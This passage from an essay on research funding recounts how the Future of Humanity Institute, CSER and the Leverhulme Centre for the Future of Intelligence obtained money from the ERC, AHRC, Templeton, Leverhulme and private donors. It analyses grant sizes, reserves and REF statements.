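Sandberg said in 2024 that the collaboration was useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". He was judging the topic, long after larger gifts meant FHI no longer needed such contracts, so his remark does not show that FHI was wrong to take the money in 2013.

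### What academic funders seldom paid for

In the same LessWrong discussion, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why FHI could be short of money even while it was winning grants. A successful academic application had to be "lean and tight". It typically covered researchers' salaries, perhaps a workshop, and a bare minimum of administration. He listed several things that were hard to fund this way:

- Core staff were scarce. The year before, he himself had been FHI's staff manager, fundraiser, press officer, administrator and conference organiser, as well as a researcher. Bostrom also lost research time to administration.
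- Reserves kept researchers employed between grants. FHI had used up its reserve to keep Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg. By April 2014 it again had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, enough for roughly seven weeks at its usual rate of spending.
- Thesis prizes of a few thousand pounds each let FHI get to know promising students cheaply.
- A summer school for talented young people remained a plan, which FHI had shelved.
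- Outreach included flying in journalists, giving away books and perhaps making a documentary.

His top priority was reserves, ahead of new researchers. Reserves could also help FHI win grants, because reviewers apparently liked to see a host institute put some of its own money into a project. Open Philanthropy made a much larger contribution to FHI's reserves in 2017.

Amlin's contract had eased the shortage of core staff, but in April 2014 two project managers, half an administrator and half a personal assistant still had to support 16 researchers and regular collaborators. FHI had less money from donors, though it was more flexible. Most of it then came from one large donation by Alexander Tamas, which paid for Dewey's fellowship until the summer of 2015, and the rest came from small gifts. FHI had hired Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety, and its programme in the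 field was named after Tamas. The donation could not have paid for an administrator or kept Armstrong on between grants, but it let Dewey work on AI safety without also having to produce research for an insurer.

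## British competitive grants and Cambridge's rejected bids

In January 2013, the year after its foundation, CSER applied for its first large grant. It asked the ERC to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year programme that would have been its first research. The proposal passed two rounds of assessment but failed in the last. That autumn CSER also applied to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), again without success. By CSER's account, reviewers ranked both proposals highly.

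### The size of the ERC bid

CSER did not name the scheme or the sum when it reported the ERC's decision. But Beckstead noted in April 2014 that CSER had recently applied for about £5 million to employ a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. This was probably the ERC bid, which he also describes as large. Over five years, the sum comes to £83,000 to £91,000 a year for each post, a little more than the £77,000 that a researcher cost FHI.

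£5 million was then about €6 million, far above the usual €2.5 million maximum for an Advanced Grant. If this was the ERC bid, CSER most likely applied for a Synergy Grant, which goes to a small group of lead researchers and has a much higher maximum. Beckstead also mentions a joint proposal by FHI and CSER that a funder had recently rejected. That proposal may have been the same bid or the one to the AHRC.

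CSER's bid was more than two and a half times what Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy, where Huw Price held a chair, had raised in research grants since 2008. The faculty had raised £1.88 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Environment template (REF5)*, a statement it wrote for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic official assessment of research at British universities. Little of this came from the research councils. REF figures show that they and the national academies together provided about £120,000 in the five years to 2013, and never more than £48,418 in one year. British charities provided about £291,000 through open competitions.

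CSER attributed the ERC's rejection to having asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. This is plausible. The ERC was already funding two projects in Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, one on the idea of human nature and one on economics in public life. They received £1.2 million and £1.3 million, about a quarter of the £5 million CSER requested, and both belonged to an established field. Bostrom also asked for much less when he won his own ERC grant. Still, applicants can't be sure why they lost, and this explanation suited CSER, which planned to send similar proposals to foundations.

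### What gifts paid for in the meantime

CSER could not start its research programmes without a grant, but it used gifts to prepare for them. It spent part of Jaan Tallinn's £60,000 of seed money on a website and a little administration. Martin Rees was organising two workshops for senior scientists and policymakers to discuss the risks of new technologies. A further £24,000 allowed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and increase his time at CSER from 30% to 80%. CSER also had a promise of £50,000 a year for three years, but needed another £20,000 a year to employ one postdoctoral researcher.

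These sums total £234,000, less than 5% of what the large application would have brought. CSER announced that Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran a New York investment fund, had also supported lectures, workshops, research networks and media work. Beckstead does not name the later donors, so the sums he lists may include some of their money.

Wage and Elenowitz also funded the writing of grant applications, which a grant can't pay for in advance and nobody reimburses if the application fails. Cambridge's philosophy faculty had a similar problem with its own staff, and from 2010 to 2018 it ran a scheme to compensate them for work on applications, including failed ones.

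Gifts of a few tens of thousands of pounds could also help CSER obtain a much larger grant. One foundation that had expressed interest in CSER normally paid half of a project's cost, and CSER hoped to cover the other half of the first year with seed money and donations. The university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities lent CSER some of an administrator's time and later provided office space for CSER's first staff.

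### The Templeton grants

In April 2014 CSER had a more modest plan for a "pilot phase". It would cost £1.5 million to £2 million and pay for a full-time director, four postdoctoral researchers and half of an administrator's time for three years. CSER was preparing a £1.5 million application to a major foundation, which Beckstead does not name, and expected an answer that November.

The grant that launched CSER's research fits this plan closely and may have resulted from the application that Beckstead mentions. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, founded by the investor John Templeton, awarded $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018, with Price as director. The University of Cambridge's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, its statement for the 2021 REF, gives the value as £1.8 million.

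According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, CSER would start with a rough model of what studying and managing such risks requires, put some of it into practice, and revise the model based on what worked. The foundation wanted practical results as well as papers, including better ways to reduce the risks. It also expected the project to greatly expand the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the risks. The Leverhulme Trust's project grants exclude this kind of community-building.

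The papers that the foundation lists include a review of methods used to estimate the probability of existential catastrophes, and a horizon scan of biological engineering, in which experts identify developments that could have large effects. Others are less closely related to the stated purpose. Two are about whether someone who is still deciding what to do can assign a probability to their own choice, a problem in decision theory that Price worked on. Another defends the use of narrative to reconstruct the past. CSER, like Bostrom with his ERC grant, evidently had some freedom to follow its researchers' interests.

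A second grant of $1,606,435 followed for December 2019 to November 2022, with Rees as director. It was about 40% smaller than the first, which the foundation now called a pilot. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes three strands of work:

- CSER would develop tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them.
- It would work with others on practical policy proposals.
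- It would build up a group of people in government, industry and civil society who could use the research.

Cambridge's statement for the 2021 REF gives later dates for both grants, 2015 to 2020 for the first and 2020 to 2023 for the second, so CSER probably took longer to spend the money than planned. The statement also lists £669,000 from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity, for 2018 to 2023, and £4.8 million in philanthropic funding. CSER had almost 20 researchers by then.

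Most of the researchers had fixed-term contracts or contracts that lasted only as long as the funding. CSER and CFI appointed people "where funding can be found". They encouraged junior researchers to apply for grants that would extend their jobs, and advised them to keep publishing in their original disciplines. Cambridge expected some to return to those disciplines, where they could spread the centres' ideas, and others to stay in the new fields, and it supported both paths.

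A gift later funded CSER's leadership for longer than either Templeton grant would have. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant and credits the institute's support with funding a full five-year post for CSER's next director, Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023. The large application that failed ten years earlier had included a full-time director.

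### Ten million pounds for CFI

CSER's most successful application created a separate centre, CFI. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at CSER, and the University of Cambridge (2015) announced the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million grant on 3 December 2015. Price became CFI's director, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led CFI's work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

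Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the money would last ten years and create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities. At FHI's 2014 prices, ten researchers would have cost £770,000 of the £1 million available each year. CFI planned to hire an executive director first and to fill most of the research posts from April 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the grant's length was one of its main benefits, because talented people could expect a lasting career in the field.

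This success complicates CSER's explanation for its failure at the ERC. CFI fitted a traditional discipline no better than CSER did, and it received twice as much money, though over twice as long. One difference was that the Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", so novelty probably helped the bid. Another was that CSER's work on AI concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whereas CFI would also study autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence and other questions that did not depend on a catastrophe. AI also attracted much more interest in 2015 than in 2013. It is hard to tell which of these differences mattered most.

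In 2015 CSER and FHI jointly won £1 million for technical and policy research on advanced AI in a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute. CSER named Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy as the source of the money. The award probably overlaps with the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won from the institute that year.

CFI had attracted about £2 million in further research funding by the time of the 2021 REF. According to the University of Cambridge, some of it came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project led by Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon on how different cultures imagine AI. The Leverhulme grant was due to end in 2026.

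### FHI's smaller applications

FHI won a Leverhulme grant of its own by April 2014, for research on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how to compare futures with different numbers of people. This matters to existential risk research because how bad extinction would be depends partly on whether it is a loss that future people never live. The grant was to pay for Toby Ord, part of the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves's time, and a new researcher.

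The University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, its statement for the 2021 REF, very probably refers to the same grant when it mentions the "major Leverhulme award" won by Greaves. Neither Beckstead nor the university gives the amount. Greaves first received money from Oxford's internal John Fell Fund to develop her ideas. The Leverhulme award then allowed her to prepare the Global Priorities Institute, a new Oxford centre that studies how to do the most good with limited resources. This institute, though separate from FHI, may have been the most lasting result of FHI's grant. It opened in early 2018 and had raised £4.5 million from donors and funding bodies by the time of the REF statement.

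FHI's other application in April 2014 was a small joint bid to the AHRC, then in the final round. It would have paid part of Anders Sandberg's salary and employed a postdoctoral researcher half-time for a year. By FHI's figures, the research post would have cost around £40,000, before the extra charges that full economic costing adds to council grants. The outcome is unclear.

In its statement, Oxford credits FHI with £8.2 million of research income and £1.3 million of donations during the REF period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Oxford must have counted at least part of Open Philanthropy's money as research income, because the funder's 2017 gift alone was £1.6 million, more than all the donations in the statement. The ERC grant and the Amlin contract together account for £2.7 million at most. The £8.2 million is therefore not evidence that FHI had substantial support from the research councils.

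### Research council and European awards up to 2026

The universities' own records show few research council awards to the three centres. Cambridge's statement for the 2021 REF does not name any at CSER or CFI, and neither does *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, the university's list for the arts, humanities and social sciences, as it stood in November 2026. Both records are incomplete, since the statement gives only examples of CSER's grants and the list is a sample without amounts or dates.

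The university's statement also reported a total of more than £20 million for the two centres. CSER's two Templeton grants, Isaac Newton Trust money and philanthropic funding come to about £8.6 million, and CFI's Leverhulme grant and additional research funding come to about £12 million. Together these make about £20.6 million, which leaves little room for a large council grant to CSER before 2021. CFI's £2 million in additional research funding could include a council grant.

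The table sets the two current awards listed under CSER beside five public awards to other Cambridge researchers.

| Funder | Investigator | Topic | Amount and dates | Held at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Medical Sciences | Charlotte Hammer | Outbreaks of dangerous diseases where societies and ecosystems are under strain | Active in 2026 | CSER |
| Minderoo Foundation, a private charity | Constantin Arnscheidt | Cascading catastrophes from lethal humidity | Active in 2026 | CSER |
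| Natural Environment Research Council | Anne Ferguson-Smith, Bhaskar Vira and 30 others | Landscape regeneration, species extinction and climate change | Active in 2026 | Several departments |
| AHRC | Liba Taub and colleagues | The trade in scientific instruments, 1550–1914 | £1 million, 2021–2024 | History and Philosophy of Science |
| AHRC | Simon Schaffer | The Board of Longitude | About £0.8 million, 2010–2015 | History and Philosophy of Science |
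| ERC | Tim Lewens | The science of human nature | £1.2 million, 2011–2016 | History and Philosophy of Science |
| ERC | Tiago Mata | Economics in public life | £1.3 million, 2012–2016 | History and Philosophy of Science |

Neither award at CSER comes from a research council. Arnscheidt's topic, how one disaster could set off others, is close to the centre's main subject. Hammer's is mostly outbreaks that would not come close to causing extinction, though research on them may also help with worse ones.

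Awards to people who only work with a centre are easy to misattribute to it. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist who has written papers with CSER staff, is one of the 32 investigators on the Natural Environment Research Council's grant. He holds it as a member of the zoology department, and the "extinction" in its title refers to species other than humans. Stephen John, who helped to lead CFI's programme on the philosophy and ethics of AI until 2019, won a rapid-response grant on the ethics of Covid vaccination. Cambridge lists this grant under his department's work and does not name the funder.

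The other awards in the table show that historians and philosophers in a neighbouring department could win about £1 million from the AHRC or the ERC. This suggests that CSER's difficulty was not simply that it was a humanities project at Cambridge. The funded projects each had a defined historical or philosophical subject, whereas CSER wanted to establish a new field. CSER may also have made few applications after 2013, once private foundations were paying for its research.

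The list of active grants includes no award to CSER or CFI from the ERC or the rest of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. Britain was outside this programme from 2021 to 2023, but its researchers could still enter many of the competitions, and the British government funded their winning projects through UKRI. Cambridge marks 11 of the 14 entries under its ERC heading as underwritten by UKRI. There is no sign that CSER or CFI lost a grant because of Britain's absence, although a list of winners cannot show whether uncertainty about Britain's participation discouraged anyone from applying.
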